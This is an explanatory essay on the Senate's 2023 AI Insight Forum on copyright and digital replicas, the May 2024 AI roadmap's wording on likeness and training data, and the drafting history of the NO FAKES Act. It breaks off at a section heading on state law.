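# The Senate's AI Insight Forum and 2024 AI Roadmap on Copyright and Digital Replicas

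## Gathering views: the November 2023 forum and the committee system beside it

In the autumn of 2023, four United States senators held nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence, called AI Insight Forums. The seventh (hereafter "the forum"), on November 29, covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. It brought record labels, film studios, news publishers and entertainment unions together with companies that build generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. In May 2024 the same senators published a 31-page policy document, the roadmap, which asked Senate committees to consider, among other things, whether legislation is needed against the unauthorised use of a person's name, image, likeness and voice.

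Creators brought two complaints to the Senate in those months. They objected that AI developers had copied songs, photographs, films and news articles without permission or payment to use as training data, the material they build models from. They also objected to digital replicas, realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. The same people often made both complaints, but the two fall under different bodies of law.

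### From hearing to floor

A senator who wants to change copyright law introduces a bill, and the Senate refers it to a committee. Under the Senate's standing rules, patents, copyrights and trademarks belong to the Judiciary Committee, which gives much of that work to its Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (the IP Subcommittee). The subcommittee may hold a hearing, normally a public session where witnesses give prepared statements and answer senators' questions. The next step, which most bills never reach, is the markup, where the committee amends the bill and votes on sending it to the full Senate.

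The majority leader sets the schedule on the Senate floor. A bill can pass quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but any one senator can stop this by objecting. Without unanimous consent, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it.

Chuck Schumer of New York was majority leader in 2023, so he controlled the last Senate stage of this route but none of the earlier ones. He convened the forum with Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Todd Young of Indiana. None of the four sat on the Judiciary Committee in that Congress, and a separate group of senators was drafting the law. Chris Coons of Delaware chaired the IP Subcommittee, and the roster printed with the record of a July hearing lists Thom Tillis, John Cornyn, Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn on the Republican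 side (U.S. Senate, 2023). In October 2023, Coons, Tillis, Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, who was also on Judiciary, had released a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in one's own voice and visual likeness.

### Works and persons

Copyright protects works such as recordings, films and articles, under a power the Constitution expressly gives Congress. It does not cover a face or a voice as such, and the performer often does not own the copyright in the work. Federal law allows anyone to imitate the sound of a recording, as long as the imitator makes new sounds rather than duplicating the recorded ones. A cloned voice singing a newly written song may therefore infringe no copyright.

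The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, likeness or voice. It exists mostly in state law, which varies. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer at the Motion Picture Association (the trade body of the large studios), wrote in slides for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *Practical Considerations in a New IP Right* (2025), that state laws generally cover only advertising and merchandising and exempt expressive works. One California statute, for example, exempts books, musical compositions and audiovisual works. A song that uses a clone of a singer's voice can fall outside both copyright and the right of publicity, since it is neither a copy of a protected recording nor an advertisement.

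Senators and witnesses regularly mixed copyright and digital replicas in their discussions. After a July 2023 hearing with "copyright" in its title, the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee IP Subcommittee* (2023) noted that much of the discussion had concerned "a separate, non-copyright issue", a possible federal law on names, images and likenesses.

### Why Schumer wanted something other than hearings

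Schumer gave his reasons for the forums in a June 2023 speech, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. At a hearing, each member asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated points. Schumer thought this would not produce the right policies for AI, which would have changed by the time Congress acted and on which Congress had little legislative history. He said even experts were not sure which questions policymakers should ask. He wanted developers, sceptics, workers and researchers to debate one another in one room. At a later event, covered in VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*, he said senators and their staffs would "just listen". He called the committees the "key drivers" of Congress's response and did not propose to bypass them.

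The four senators called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (the Working Group). They said they meant to complement the committee process, because AI does not fall neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction. That argument is good for AI in general but weaker for copyright, which has belonged to one committee all along. The IP Subcommittee had also already begun work on the subject. At the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), it questioned Ben Brooks of the image-generator company Stability AI, who also took part in the forum four months later. For copyright, the case for the forum therefore had to rest on bringing in more parties at once or getting them to speak more frankly.

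### Three hours on November 29

The forum ran from two to five in the afternoon, according to Axios. Schumer said in his opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), that the organisers had merged two planned ninety-minute discussions because the topics were so closely linked. They intended to spend roughly the first half on copyright and intellectual property, with questions from Schumer, Young, Heinrich and Rounds in turn, and the second half on transparency and explainability. The forum was open to other senators and Senate staff but closed to the public and the press.

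The Working Group listed 19 participants. Sony Music, Spotify and the musician and YouTuber Rick Beato represented music. The Motion Picture Association, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the stage and film crews' union IATSE represented film and television, and the News/Media Alliance, the NewsGuild and the National Association of Broadcasters represented news. Stability AI, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, Howso and OpenMined represented AI developers. Truepic, Digimarc and Credo AI sell or promote tools for checking where content comes from or how AI systems behave. The other participants were Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation.

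The group was broad but had notable gaps. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose text models were the main target of the news publishers' complaints, sent nobody to this session, although their leaders had attended the first one. No group representing book authors or illustrators took part. The number of participants also limited speaking time. Even if the hosts had said nothing, each participant would have had about nine and a half minutes in the three-hour session, and less than five in the half on copyright.

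Schumer divided the copyright problem into inputs, the protected works used to train AI systems, and outputs, the generated material whose legal use and ownership were unclear. He saw a role for Congress in promoting transparency and protecting creators' rights. In the same remarks, he warned that forcing AI companies to reveal "unnecessary amounts" of their own intellectual property would stifle innovation and help adversaries. A rule requiring developers to list their training data would have to satisfy both concerns.

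*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) makes four points. On copyright, Schumer said that "we must create and enforce protections for creators to maintain their identities", possibly with transparency about training data, while keeping the United States ahead in AI. On intellectual property, he saw a federal role in protecting American companies and ensuring that America set international standards. On transparency, he wanted stronger disclosure requirements that built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order. On explainability, he wanted people to understand why AI systems give the answers they do, especially in finance, health care and criminal justice, and he wanted companies to lead this work.

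The first point repeats the old confusion, since Schumer placed the protection of identity under copyright when it belongs to publicity law. In June he had said that when someone uses another's intellectual property, the owner should get "due credit and compensation", but his closing points in November mentioned neither payment nor fair use, the issues on which the participants disagreed most.

### Training data: what the participants wrote

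Fair use is a copyright defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts judge it case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the market for it. The dispute over AI training is mostly about the first and last factors.

Brooks defended training as fair use in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which the law firm Steptoe excerpted at length along with several other statements. He argued that a model learns ideas, facts and structures that copyright does not protect, and that this learning does not interfere with anyone's enjoyment of the originals. He doubted that the technology would exist without such learning. The Allen Institute for AI went further and called training "at minimum, fair use". It argued that courts should look for infringement only in what a system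 produces. It also argued that training data is valuable for its volume and variety, and that after filtering and conversion a dataset is no substitute for reading a book or hearing a song. The institute conceded that a model trained on protected works might produce infringing output.

The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 news and magazine organisations, disputed both steps of this argument. It rejected the word "learning", writing that language models record how words follow one another and that the order of words is the expression copyright protects. It also argued that chatbots compete with the articles they draw on, because a reader who gets a full answer has no need to visit the source. Some products fetch fresh news stories to summarise them, which makes the competition more direct. In a release on the day of the forum, the Alliance's president, Danielle Coffey,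 said that the practice "goes far beyond fair use".

Dennis Kooker of Sony Music, in his *Statement of Dennis Kooker* (2023), pointed to an existing licensing market. His company had close to 300 active catalogue licences, negotiated about 600 new agreements a year and was in talks with roughly 200 companies about AI products. If developers can routinely buy permission, the claim that they cannot work without free copying is much weaker, at least for music. Kooker's legal position was narrower than his request to Congress. He denied fair use where a model trained on music makes new music that competes in the same market. He omitted that condition when he asked Congress to confirm that copying music for training is "in itself" not fair use.

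IATSE's position is unusual because its members do not own the works they help to make. Vanessa Holtgrewe explained in the union's statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), that their health and pension plans receive payments when the copyright owners license those works, so training AI on them without a licence threatens the plans. The union opposed any expansion of fair use. It also rejected two possible compromises, drawing on comments it had filed with sibling unions at the Copyright Office. An opt-out system, which lets developers use a work until the owner objects, would put the burden on the owner. A compulsory licence, under which the law permits the use for a set fee, would take away the right to refuse and tend to lower the price.

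The Motion Picture Association (2023) took neither side on whether AI training is fair use, and called sweeping claims that it always or never is inappropriate. Its members own valuable films and also use AI in visual effects. The association wanted courts to decide each of the more than a dozen pending lawsuits on its facts, and saw no reason for Congress to amend the Copyright Act in advance. Graves, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI* (2023), likewise thought existing law could handle many of the issues.

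Few of these parties asked for a new copyright statute on training. Stability AI and IATSE both believed that current law supported them, though their readings of it conflicted. Several rights holders did want Congress to require records of training data. Kooker called it "trivially simple" for developers to keep track of this data and argued that nobody can enforce a copyright without evidence of copying. IATSE wanted developers to collect, retain and disclose such records. The Motion Picture Association also saw benefits in record-keeping, but not for studios that train tools on their own or licensed material. From the developer's side, the Allen Institute for AI said the law discourages openness because developers who publish their data give potential plaintiffs evidence. This was probably the most useful overlap in the statements for anyone drafting a bill, since Congress could pass a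 disclosure rule without first settling whether training is fair use.

### Digital replicas: agreement on the harm

The entertainment industry was less divided on replicas. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, asked for a federal intellectual property right in voice and likeness. He reported that during the union's vote on its new contract with the studios, someone had circulated a deepfake of him saying things about the deal that he did not believe. The contract, which followed a four-month strike, secured consent and payment for replicas, but only in film, television and streaming. Crabtree-Ireland considered the patchwork of state laws badly suited to other uses and welcomed the NO FAKES draft.

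Kooker also supported the draft. Sony Music had asked platforms nearly 10,000 times to take down unauthorised deepfakes of its artists, and he complained that platforms used gaps in the law as an excuse for delay. The figure covers only one company's requests, with no breakdown by platform or outcome, so it is better evidence of the scale of the problem than of how platforms responded.

The Motion Picture Association shared the performers' concern and accepted that targeted legislation "may be appropriate", but much of its statement concerned the First Amendment. It argued that a law restricting replicas restricts speech based on its content and so must survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing the replacement of professional performers without their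 consent might be such an interest, since replacement threatens their living. But filmmakers have long put real people into invented scenes, as *Forrest Gump* did with three presidents, and the association wanted the law to permit such uses.

It listed the exemptions it considered the minimum: parody, criticism and news, documentaries and biographical works, incidental uses, and any portrayal of a person as himself or herself, however fictional the story. Read literally, the last exemption would let a studio place a replica of a living actor in an invented plot without the actor's permission, provided the actor appears under his or her own identity, which is hard to reconcile with SAG-AFTRA's demand for informed consent.

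Sony and the studios also differed over state law. Sony's Kooker wanted a federal right that "sets a floor across all fifty states", which would leave states free to protect people more strongly. The Motion Picture Association wanted federal law to override state laws on replicas in films, television programmes and other expressive works, so that one national rule applied. Stability AI doubted that a new federal law was needed, and Brooks wrote that existing legal frameworks already govern AI outputs, including the use of a protected likeness.

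### The closed door

Gabby Miller (2023) interviewed participants for the website Tech Policy Press, and her *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* gives the fullest outside account of the session. She identified federal protection for digital likenesses as one of the biggest points of tension. Crabtree-Ireland argued for the NO FAKES draft, while Sheffner told her that the studios were working with the sponsors' staff on First Amendment protections that would let the studios support it. She lists five senators besides the hosts who attended at least part of the session, including Judiciary chair Dick Durbin and committee members Amy Klobuchar and Alex Padilla. Her list does not include Coons or Tillis, who led the IP Subcommittee.

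Criticism of the format had started well before this, peaking in September 2023 at the first forum, which Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives attended. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called that meeting a "giant cocktail party" for the technology industry and asked why the Senate would take advice from monopolists and then shut out the public (Jalonick and O'Brien 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the press was excluded (Michigan Public 2023) and that those attending could not ask questions (Washington Examiner, *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation after forum*).

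Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) reported further reactions. John Kennedy of Louisiana thought nobody could learn much from three-minute presentations. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wanted the executives to testify under oath and said the forum "is not designed to produce legislation", but his own subcommittee would produce some. Hawley, Kennedy and Blumenthal all sat on the Judiciary Committee, so part of the quarrel was about who would write the law. Durbin, their chairman, said he generally leaned towards open meetings but considered this "not a bad step".

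The organisers defended the format by saying it encouraged candour. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, that the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished" and that more than 60 senators had come. Cory Booker of New Jersey said the hosts had wanted people to feel comfortable speaking. The Working Group later wrote that, with senators as moderators, experts who seldom met could challenge one another.

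Unions and rights holders outnumbered AI developers at the November session, so the complaint about a party for big technology companies fits it poorly. The lack of a transcript is a stronger objection. The Working Group published written statements from all 19 participants, and Schumer's office released his opening and closing remarks. The public can therefore read what each side wanted, often in precise legal terms, but cannot learn which questions the senators asked, who answered whom, or whether anyone made concessions.

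The written statements are poor evidence of what was said at the forum because participants prepared them beforehand. The News/Media Alliance submitted its text in advance and planned separate oral remarks. SAG-AFTRA's posted statement still has its tracked edits, including a deleted phrase saying that Kooker and Sheffner would be in the room, and a reminder that a companion House bill might not appear by the day of the meeting. Later interviews fill some gaps. Rudin told Miller that she had argued at the forum that AI companies may not need so much data and simply do not know how to manage with less. But second-hand accounts are imprecise too. Miller presents the studios' objection to "MADE WITH AI" labels as one of their reservations about the NO FAKES draft, whereas the association's written statement raises it in a different chapter, as an argument against a hypothetical labelling rule.

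Outsiders cannot check whether people spoke more frankly behind closed doors. Where comparison is possible, as with Sheffner, what a participant told a reporter afterwards closely matches the prepared text. Public questioning had already drawn out one plain admission. At the July hearing, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii pressed Brooks on whether his company paid for its data, and he replied that for the initial training on billions of images "there is no arrangement in place", as PetaPixel's *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using 'Billions' of Images Without Consent* (2023) reported. Brooks later told the closed forum in writing that hard questions about AI are "best scrutinized out in the open".

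When the last two forums ended on December 6, Rounds told reporters it was time for the committees to step in and say what interested them. The only official account of the November discussion is the paragraph the Working Group wrote for the roadmap five months later.

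## Setting the agenda: what the May 2024 roadmap asked of committees

On May 15, 2024, the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released the roadmap, a list of suggestions for the Senate's committees. It contains no bill text, the Senate never voted on it, and no committee had to act on it. The senators wrote that its contents "merit bipartisan consideration" and that the list was not exhaustive. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations. The most prominent was to spend at least $32 billion a year in federal funds on non-defence AI. Nine recommendations are in the section on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, which has the same title as the November forum.

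### The nine requests

The senators addressed all nine requests to "the relevant committees" without naming any. Four have little to do with creators. In those four, the senators asked committees to consider a common approach to telling the public about AI systems, evaluate whether some tasks need best practices on how far to automate them, review what federal agencies must tell their employees about new technology, and consider a public education campaign on AI.

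In a single sentence on training data, the roadmap asks committees to consider "federal policy issues" about the data sets developers use, including those that may contain sensitive personal data or copyrighted works, and to evaluate whether transparency requirements are needed. Sony Music and IATSE had asked for a record-keeping duty at the forum, but the senators left open whether any requirements were needed. They went further on medicine, asking committees to consider legislation that would give health providers and the public information about the data behind medical AI products. The 31-page roadmap does not mention fair use, licensing or payment for training.

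Some readers read too much into that sentence. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, thought it might signal that lawmakers would favour the people who create data over the laboratories that want it. The law-firm blog IP Update wrote that the Working Group planned to shield developers from infringement claims in return for disclosure and had raised the possibility of compulsory licensing, but neither idea is in the roadmap.

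Two requests concern content provenance, which is information attached to a file that shows where it came from and whether AI made or changed it. For a viewer to see this information, a camera or AI program must attach it, and the platform where someone posts the file must keep and display it. The Working Group asked committees to consider developing legislation that gives makers of generative software, cameras and microphones an incentive to supply the information. It asked them only to consider whether a law is needed to require or encourage platforms to maintain access to it, and displaying it would be voluntary. It also asked committees to review forthcoming executive-branch reports on the subject. The senators had evidently thought about provenance in more detail than about training data, and they wrote in their summary of the forum that participants discussed it "at length".

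The senators also asked committees to review reports by the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office on AI and intellectual property, and then "take action as deemed appropriate" to keep the United States in the lead. The U.S. Copyright Office's *USCO Letter on AI and Copyright Initiative Update* (2024) had said that the office would release its report that year, so there was a reason to wait. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024) described the senators as deferring to the two offices. The request sets no deadline and does not specify what action might follow, so a committee could comply by reading the reports and doing nothing more.

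The remaining request, on name, image, likeness and voice, is the one that matters most for digital replicas.

A tenth passage that bears on creators is in a different part of the roadmap, under "High Impact Uses of AI". The senators recognised the concerns of "professional content creators and publishers", especially given the importance of local news, and said that consolidation in journalism had left small towns and rural areas with fewer local outlets. They suggested that committees "may wish to examine" AI's effects in this area and develop legislation. They did not mention the publishers' main complaint at the forum, that chatbots copy their articles and then compete with them.

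### From "consider" to "support"

The senators used much firmer language on some other subjects. The table runs roughly from the weakest wording to the strongest.

| Wording | Subject |
|---|---|
| Committees "may wish to examine" | Content creators, publishers and local news |
| "evaluate whether there is a need" | Transparency rules for training data |
| "consider whether there is a need for legislation" | Name, image, likeness and voice |
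| "consider developing legislation" | Incentives for content provenance |
| "supports consideration of legislation" | Intimate images and "other harmful deepfakes" |
| "develop legislation" | Child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material |
| "supports a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" | Personal data |
| "by passing the CREATE AI Act" | A shared national resource for AI research |

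The senators did not explain how strongly they meant each verb, so some of the middle rows could change places, but the strongest and weakest requests are clear enough. The four senators wanted Congress to pass a privacy law and the CREATE AI Act, a bill already introduced. They did not say whether they wanted a law on likeness.

The likeness request begins "Consider whether there is a need for legislation", although people often cite it as an endorsement. A committee could satisfy the request by holding a hearing and concluding that state law is good enough. The IP Subcommittee had held a hearing on the NO FAKES draft about two weeks before the roadmap came out.

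The request describes a possible law against unauthorised use of a person's name, image, likeness and voice, "consistent with First Amendment principles". The Motion Picture Association had devoted much of its forum statement to that condition, which appears in none of the other eight requests. The last words, "as it relates to AI", limit the subject further. The request does not cover an advertiser who prints an actor's photograph on a poster without permission, unless AI is involved. It does cover more than digital replicas, since someone can misuse a name without copying a voice or a face.

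A second sentence lists the people lawmakers should consider if they write such a law, including professional creators, victims of fraud and people whose intimate images others have distributed without consent. These groups may need different laws. A grandmother who sends money after hearing a clone of her grandson's voice is a victim of fraud, but she could not enforce a right in one's own voice, because the voice is his. A singer whose cloned voice appears on a new song, however, may have a claim even if no listener was fooled.

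The phrase "unauthorized digital replicas" comes from the appendix, where the Working Group summarised each forum in a paragraph, and does not appear in the request itself. According to that summary, participants told stories of creators "struggling to maintain their identities and brands" as such replicas became more common. Schumer called outright for protections in his closing remarks that day, but six months later the senators were asking whether any were needed.

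The summary reports only one point of agreement on copyright, which is that the country has "a key role" in working out how the law should apply to AI. Stability AI and Sony Music could both accept that because it leaves the answer open.

Press coverage tended to drop the conditional wording. MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost* said the roadmap "calls for" legislation against unauthorised use of likeness. The National Law Review, however, kept the phrase "whether there is a need" and pointed out that federal recognition of publicity rights would be a major shift in intellectual property law.

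### Why the roadmap does not mention NO FAKES

The roadmap's section on intellectual property and copyright does not name any bill, although the NO FAKES draft was already public and participants had praised it at the forum. BNN Bloomberg (2024) treated the bipartisan proposal to protect artists from AI mimicry as separate from the roadmap.

One procedural explanation is that NO FAKES had no Senate number in May 2024, because its sponsors did not introduce it until late July, as SAG-AFTRA noted. All six pending bills that the Working Group cited elsewhere had Senate numbers. The House had its own likeness bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, which the recording industry's trade association had endorsed in January (Hollabaugh (2024), in *RIAA Releases Statement Supporting No AI Fraud Act*), but the senators cited no House bills on any subject.

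The other explanation is that the majority leader was being cautious, since the sponsors were still negotiating with the studios over free speech and a strong endorsement would have meant taking a side.

The privacy passage helps separate the two explanations. The American Privacy Rights Act, a federal privacy bill, was also only a discussion draft at the time, and as MeriTalk observed, the roadmap does not mention it either. Yet the senators explicitly supported a strong federal privacy law and listed what it should cover. They could have backed likeness protection in the same way, without naming a draft. The missing bill number therefore explains why the roadmap does not name NO FAKES, but not why it uses a weak verb. Caution better explains the verb, though none of the four senators gave a public reason for the wording.

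### The case for leaving the drafting to committees

On the day of the release, Schumer defended the general approach, saying "It's the committees that do the legislating" (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). He again pointed to Congress's inexperience with AI, this time as a reason for humility. He did not want to hold back bills that were ready before others. Earlier in May, he had said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). He hoped to pass some legislation by the end of the year.

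Critics said the Working Group had produced very little in a year. A commentary in Fortune (2024) complained of "zero tangible proposals for regulations" and quoted Schumer's explanation to the *New York Times* that AI was changing too quickly and the group "didn't want to rush this". Frazier reported that Schumer responded to complaints about the lack of legislative proposals by saying the roadmap's purpose was to inform committees.

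The approach worked best where a committee already had bills to consider. On the day of the release, the Rules Committee voted on three bills about AI in elections (Jalonick, 2024, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*). Schumer called those bills some of the Senate's highest priorities. In his floor speech, he also named the Commerce, Homeland Security and Armed Services committees as already working on AI. He did not name Judiciary, although he added that "the list goes on and on". He mentioned "the creative community and intellectual property" as a problem Congress had to deal with.

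Leaving the details of a likeness law to the Judiciary Committee was reasonable, since its members had written the draft and were hearing objections to it. But a bill's sponsors have good reason to want a sign that the majority leader will give it floor time, and the likeness proposal got no such sign in May, though the election bills did.

### Reactions from creators, technology groups and critics

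The entertainment unions welcomed the roadmap. Matthew Loeb, the president of IATSE, said that it prioritised "maintaining strong copyright and IP laws", although the roadmap does not set that priority. Its closest passages only ask committees to consider training data and review the agencies' reports. IATSE was also impatient with the wording, and said Congress must "not only consider but proceed expediently with legislation". It pointed to a House bill on training data disclosure that it had already endorsed.

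SAG-AFTRA also supported the roadmap. The union counts protection against the misuse of voice and likeness among its top legislative priorities, yet its magazine's account of the roadmap covered jobs, testing and explainability but not the likeness request. Crabtree-Ireland praised the idea that AI should supplement workers, not replace them. The Copyright Alliance's *May 2024 Roundup of Copyright News* (2024) was more neutral and stated that the roadmap "does not call for specific legislation". That is accurate for copyright, but not for the CREATE AI Act.

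Groups of songwriters, composers and visual artists responded to the roadmap by asking for much more. In Music Creators North America's *Creator AI legislative proposal regarding the ingestion of works by GenAI systems*, they thanked Heinrich for the roadmap and sent him draft statutory language that would give human authors an exclusive right to allow or refuse the use of their works in generative AI systems. Fair use would not apply, although defendants could still raise constitutional defences. Employees would hold this right even in works whose copyright belongs to their employer, and could transfer it only in a document signed after the law took effect. A developer with a licence from a film studio might then also need permission from the composer of the score. Studios and record labels would have strong reasons to oppose that, so even rights holders had not agreed on a bill that the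 senators could endorse.

Technology groups mostly praised the roadmap's general approach and said little about copyright or likeness. In responses collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), Todd O'Boyle of the industry group Chamber of Progress called the roadmap "a strong start". Hodan Omaar of the think tank Center for Data Innovation wanted committees to use guidelines and incentives instead of new regulation where they could. The roadmap's provenance request already tends toward this approach for software and camera makers.

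Civil society groups were harsher, and several objected to the roadmap's noncommittal wording. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society called it "a warmed-over white paper of suggestions for Congress to 'consider' or 'explore.'" Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told The Hill that she had read "a lot of 'send to committee to consider'" and few legislative proposals. The consumer group Public Citizen listed the "appropriation of creators' work" among the harms that Congress urgently needed to address.

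The critics wanted different things on copyright. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Miller and Hendrix that the senators should have called for AI companies to comply with existing intellectual property laws. She considered the remark on publishers "oblique" and expected any help for journalism to come too late. Chris Lewis, the president of the digital rights group Public Knowledge, was glad that the senators had considered the misuse of ordinary people's likenesses as well as those of public figures, but he complained that the roadmap did not mention the importance of protecting fair use. Loeb would probably not have welcomed the roadmap if it had satisfied Lewis on this point, since IATSE had told the senators at the forum that it opposed any expansion of fair use.

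## Writing and moving a digital replica bill

The IP Subcommittee took up digital replicas before the forum. Coons opened its July 12, 2023 hearing on AI and copyright with a version of "New York, New York" that used lyrics from ChatGPT and a clone of Frank Sinatra's voice. He had the rights holders' permission. At a later hearing, he asked whether the song would have violated Sinatra's rights to his voice or style without that permission (Iyer, 2024, *Transcript*), a question to which copyright law offered no good answer. In July 2023, Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group asked for a federal right of publicity, and Dana Rao of the software company Adobe proposed a narrower right against deliberate impersonation by AI. The NO FAKES discussion draft came out that October, so participants in the November forum already had a specific text to support or criticize.

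### The April 2024 hearing

The subcommittee held a public hearing on the draft on April 30, 2024, fifteen days before the roadmap came out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The NO FAKES Act* (2024) lists six witnesses. Two of them, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA and Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, had been at the forum. The others were the singer FKA twigs, Robert Kyncl of Warner Music Group, Graham Davies of the Digital Media Association, and Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego. The Digital Media Association represents streaming services such as Spotify, which had sent a representative to the forum. The other link between the two processes is Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who had testified in July 2023.

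Crabtree-Ireland again described the deepfake of him from the contract vote, which he said had misled tens of thousands of people. He opposed broad, categorical exemptions for speech in a digital replica law and preferred to let courts weigh the performer's interest against the speaker's in each case. He wanted heirs to inherit the right to control digital replicas, but wanted a time limit on any transfer during a performer's life, to prevent "digital indentured servitude".

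Sheffner again cited *Forrest Gump* and again asked that federal law override state law. He thanked the drafters for getting "much of the way there" on exemptions, but disagreed with Crabtree-Ireland about their form. He argued that a studio about to spend a hundred million dollars on a film needs to know beforehand whether an exemption applies, and that under a balancing test it would find out only after someone sued. He also wanted to limit the right to replicas that replace performances by living performers. At the forum, his association had accepted that targeted legislation might be appropriate. He now urged the senators to ask first whether laws on fraud, defamation and publicity already covered the harm, and said they often would.

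Witnesses at the public hearing therefore took much the same positions as participants in the closed forum, but their views were more detailed and better documented. They testified under oath, and the committee published their written testimony and their answers to senators' follow-up questions. Much of the bargaining happened outside the hearing. Coons said the sponsors had held dozens of meetings on the draft in six months and received "hundreds if not thousands" of proposed changes.

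Tillis told the witnesses, "There is a need for legislation." Two weeks later, the roadmap called for committees to consider whether legislation was needed. Coons mentioned the forums in his opening remarks and credited Schumer with encouraging committees to work on AI, but he was already planning to introduce a bill in May. He and his co-sponsors introduced it on July 31, 2024.

### How the text changed

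Coons named five unsettled issues at the hearing: whether to add a notice-and-takedown process, which speech to exempt, how long the right should last after death, whether to override state law, and how people with little money could enforce the right. The sponsors revisited these issues in each new version of the bill.

| Version | Main features or changes |
|---|---|
| Discussion draft, October 2023 | Liability for producing a replica, and for platforms that knowingly host one; 70 years of protection after death; no override of state law |
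| Bill of July 2024 | Notice and takedown; a shorter but renewable term after death; partial override of state law |
| Bill of April 2025 | Blocking of repeat uploads; liability for some cloning tools; penalties of up to $750,000 per work for platforms |
| Bill of May 2026 (S. 4591) | A way for users to contest removals; exclusions for libraries and universities |
| Committee text, June 2026 | Easier renewal after death; protection for chance resemblances |

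The Copyright Office published its report on digital replicas, one of the reports the roadmap had told committees to review, on the same day the sponsors introduced the 2024 bill. The office concluded that a new federal law was urgently needed and that it should protect everyone, not just celebrities. It recommended liability for distributing a replica, but not for merely making one, and only where the distributor had actual knowledge. It supported notice and takedown. Like Crabtree-Ireland, it preferred to protect speech through a balancing test rather than a list of exemptions. If Congress protected the dead at all, the office wanted an initial term of less than 20 years. It also advised against fully overriding state law.

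#### Platforms

Under strict liability, a platform would owe damages for hosting an unauthorised replica even if it had no way of recognising it. This would give platforms the strongest reason to look for replicas, but also to remove anything doubtful. The 2023 draft instead made platforms liable only if they had knowledge, which left open how anyone would prove what a platform knew. Davies said that streaming services are last in the supply chain and cannot tell whether a recording is legitimate. Ramsey recommended a takedown system with a right of reply for the person who posted the material. Performers also had reason to want takedown, because it is much faster than a lawsuit.

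Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a platform built on user uploads becomes liable only after it receives a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. It is not liable if it removes the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". It must also remove later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. Most other defendants are liable only if they actually know that the use is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out.

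A summary from the law firm Holland & Knight (Donaldson, 2026) describes the bill as covering people who "produce or distribute" unauthorised replicas, but the liability clause is narrower. It covers making a replica available to the public and distributing tools designed mainly to copy specific people without permission. It does not cover making a replica and keeping it private, and it mostly excludes general-purpose voice software.

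The bill's limit to public communications also weakens one of the sponsors' arguments. In April 2024 Coons spoke of scammers who call grandparents with a clone of a grandchild's voice. A private call is probably not a public communication, so the bill may not cover it. The bill would cover the fake celebrity endorsements he mentioned, provided someone could find the advertiser or send the platform a notice.

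#### Speech

The sponsors mostly chose the studios' approach of listing exemptions. The 2026 text exempts news, documentaries and biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. Courts would still have to judge whether commentary or satire is "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest".

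A biographical work may include "some degree of fictionalization", but it loses the exemption if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. *Forrest Gump* would probably keep the exemption, because few viewers think that President Kennedy took part in the film. A new film with a realistic replica of a living actor playing himself probably would not. This limit closes most of the gap in the exemption the studios had proposed to the forum.

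#### Rights after death

Crabtree-Ireland wanted a right that heirs could inherit. Sheffner objected that heirs, or companies that bought the rights from them, could then censor portrayals they disliked. The sponsors replaced the draft's 70-year term after death with an initial ten-year term, renewable for five years at a time up to the same 70-year limit. To renew, the holder must show authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years.

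The committee's June 2026 amendment made that test very easy for performers' estates to meet, because the continued sale of an old recording or film now counts as public use. It also lets the estates of people who died at least ten years before enactment register within 90 days of the law taking effect, if they can show recent use. Sinatra died in 1998 and his records still sell, so whoever holds his rights could probably control clones of his voice until 2068. A private person's family would usually have that control for ten years.

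#### State law

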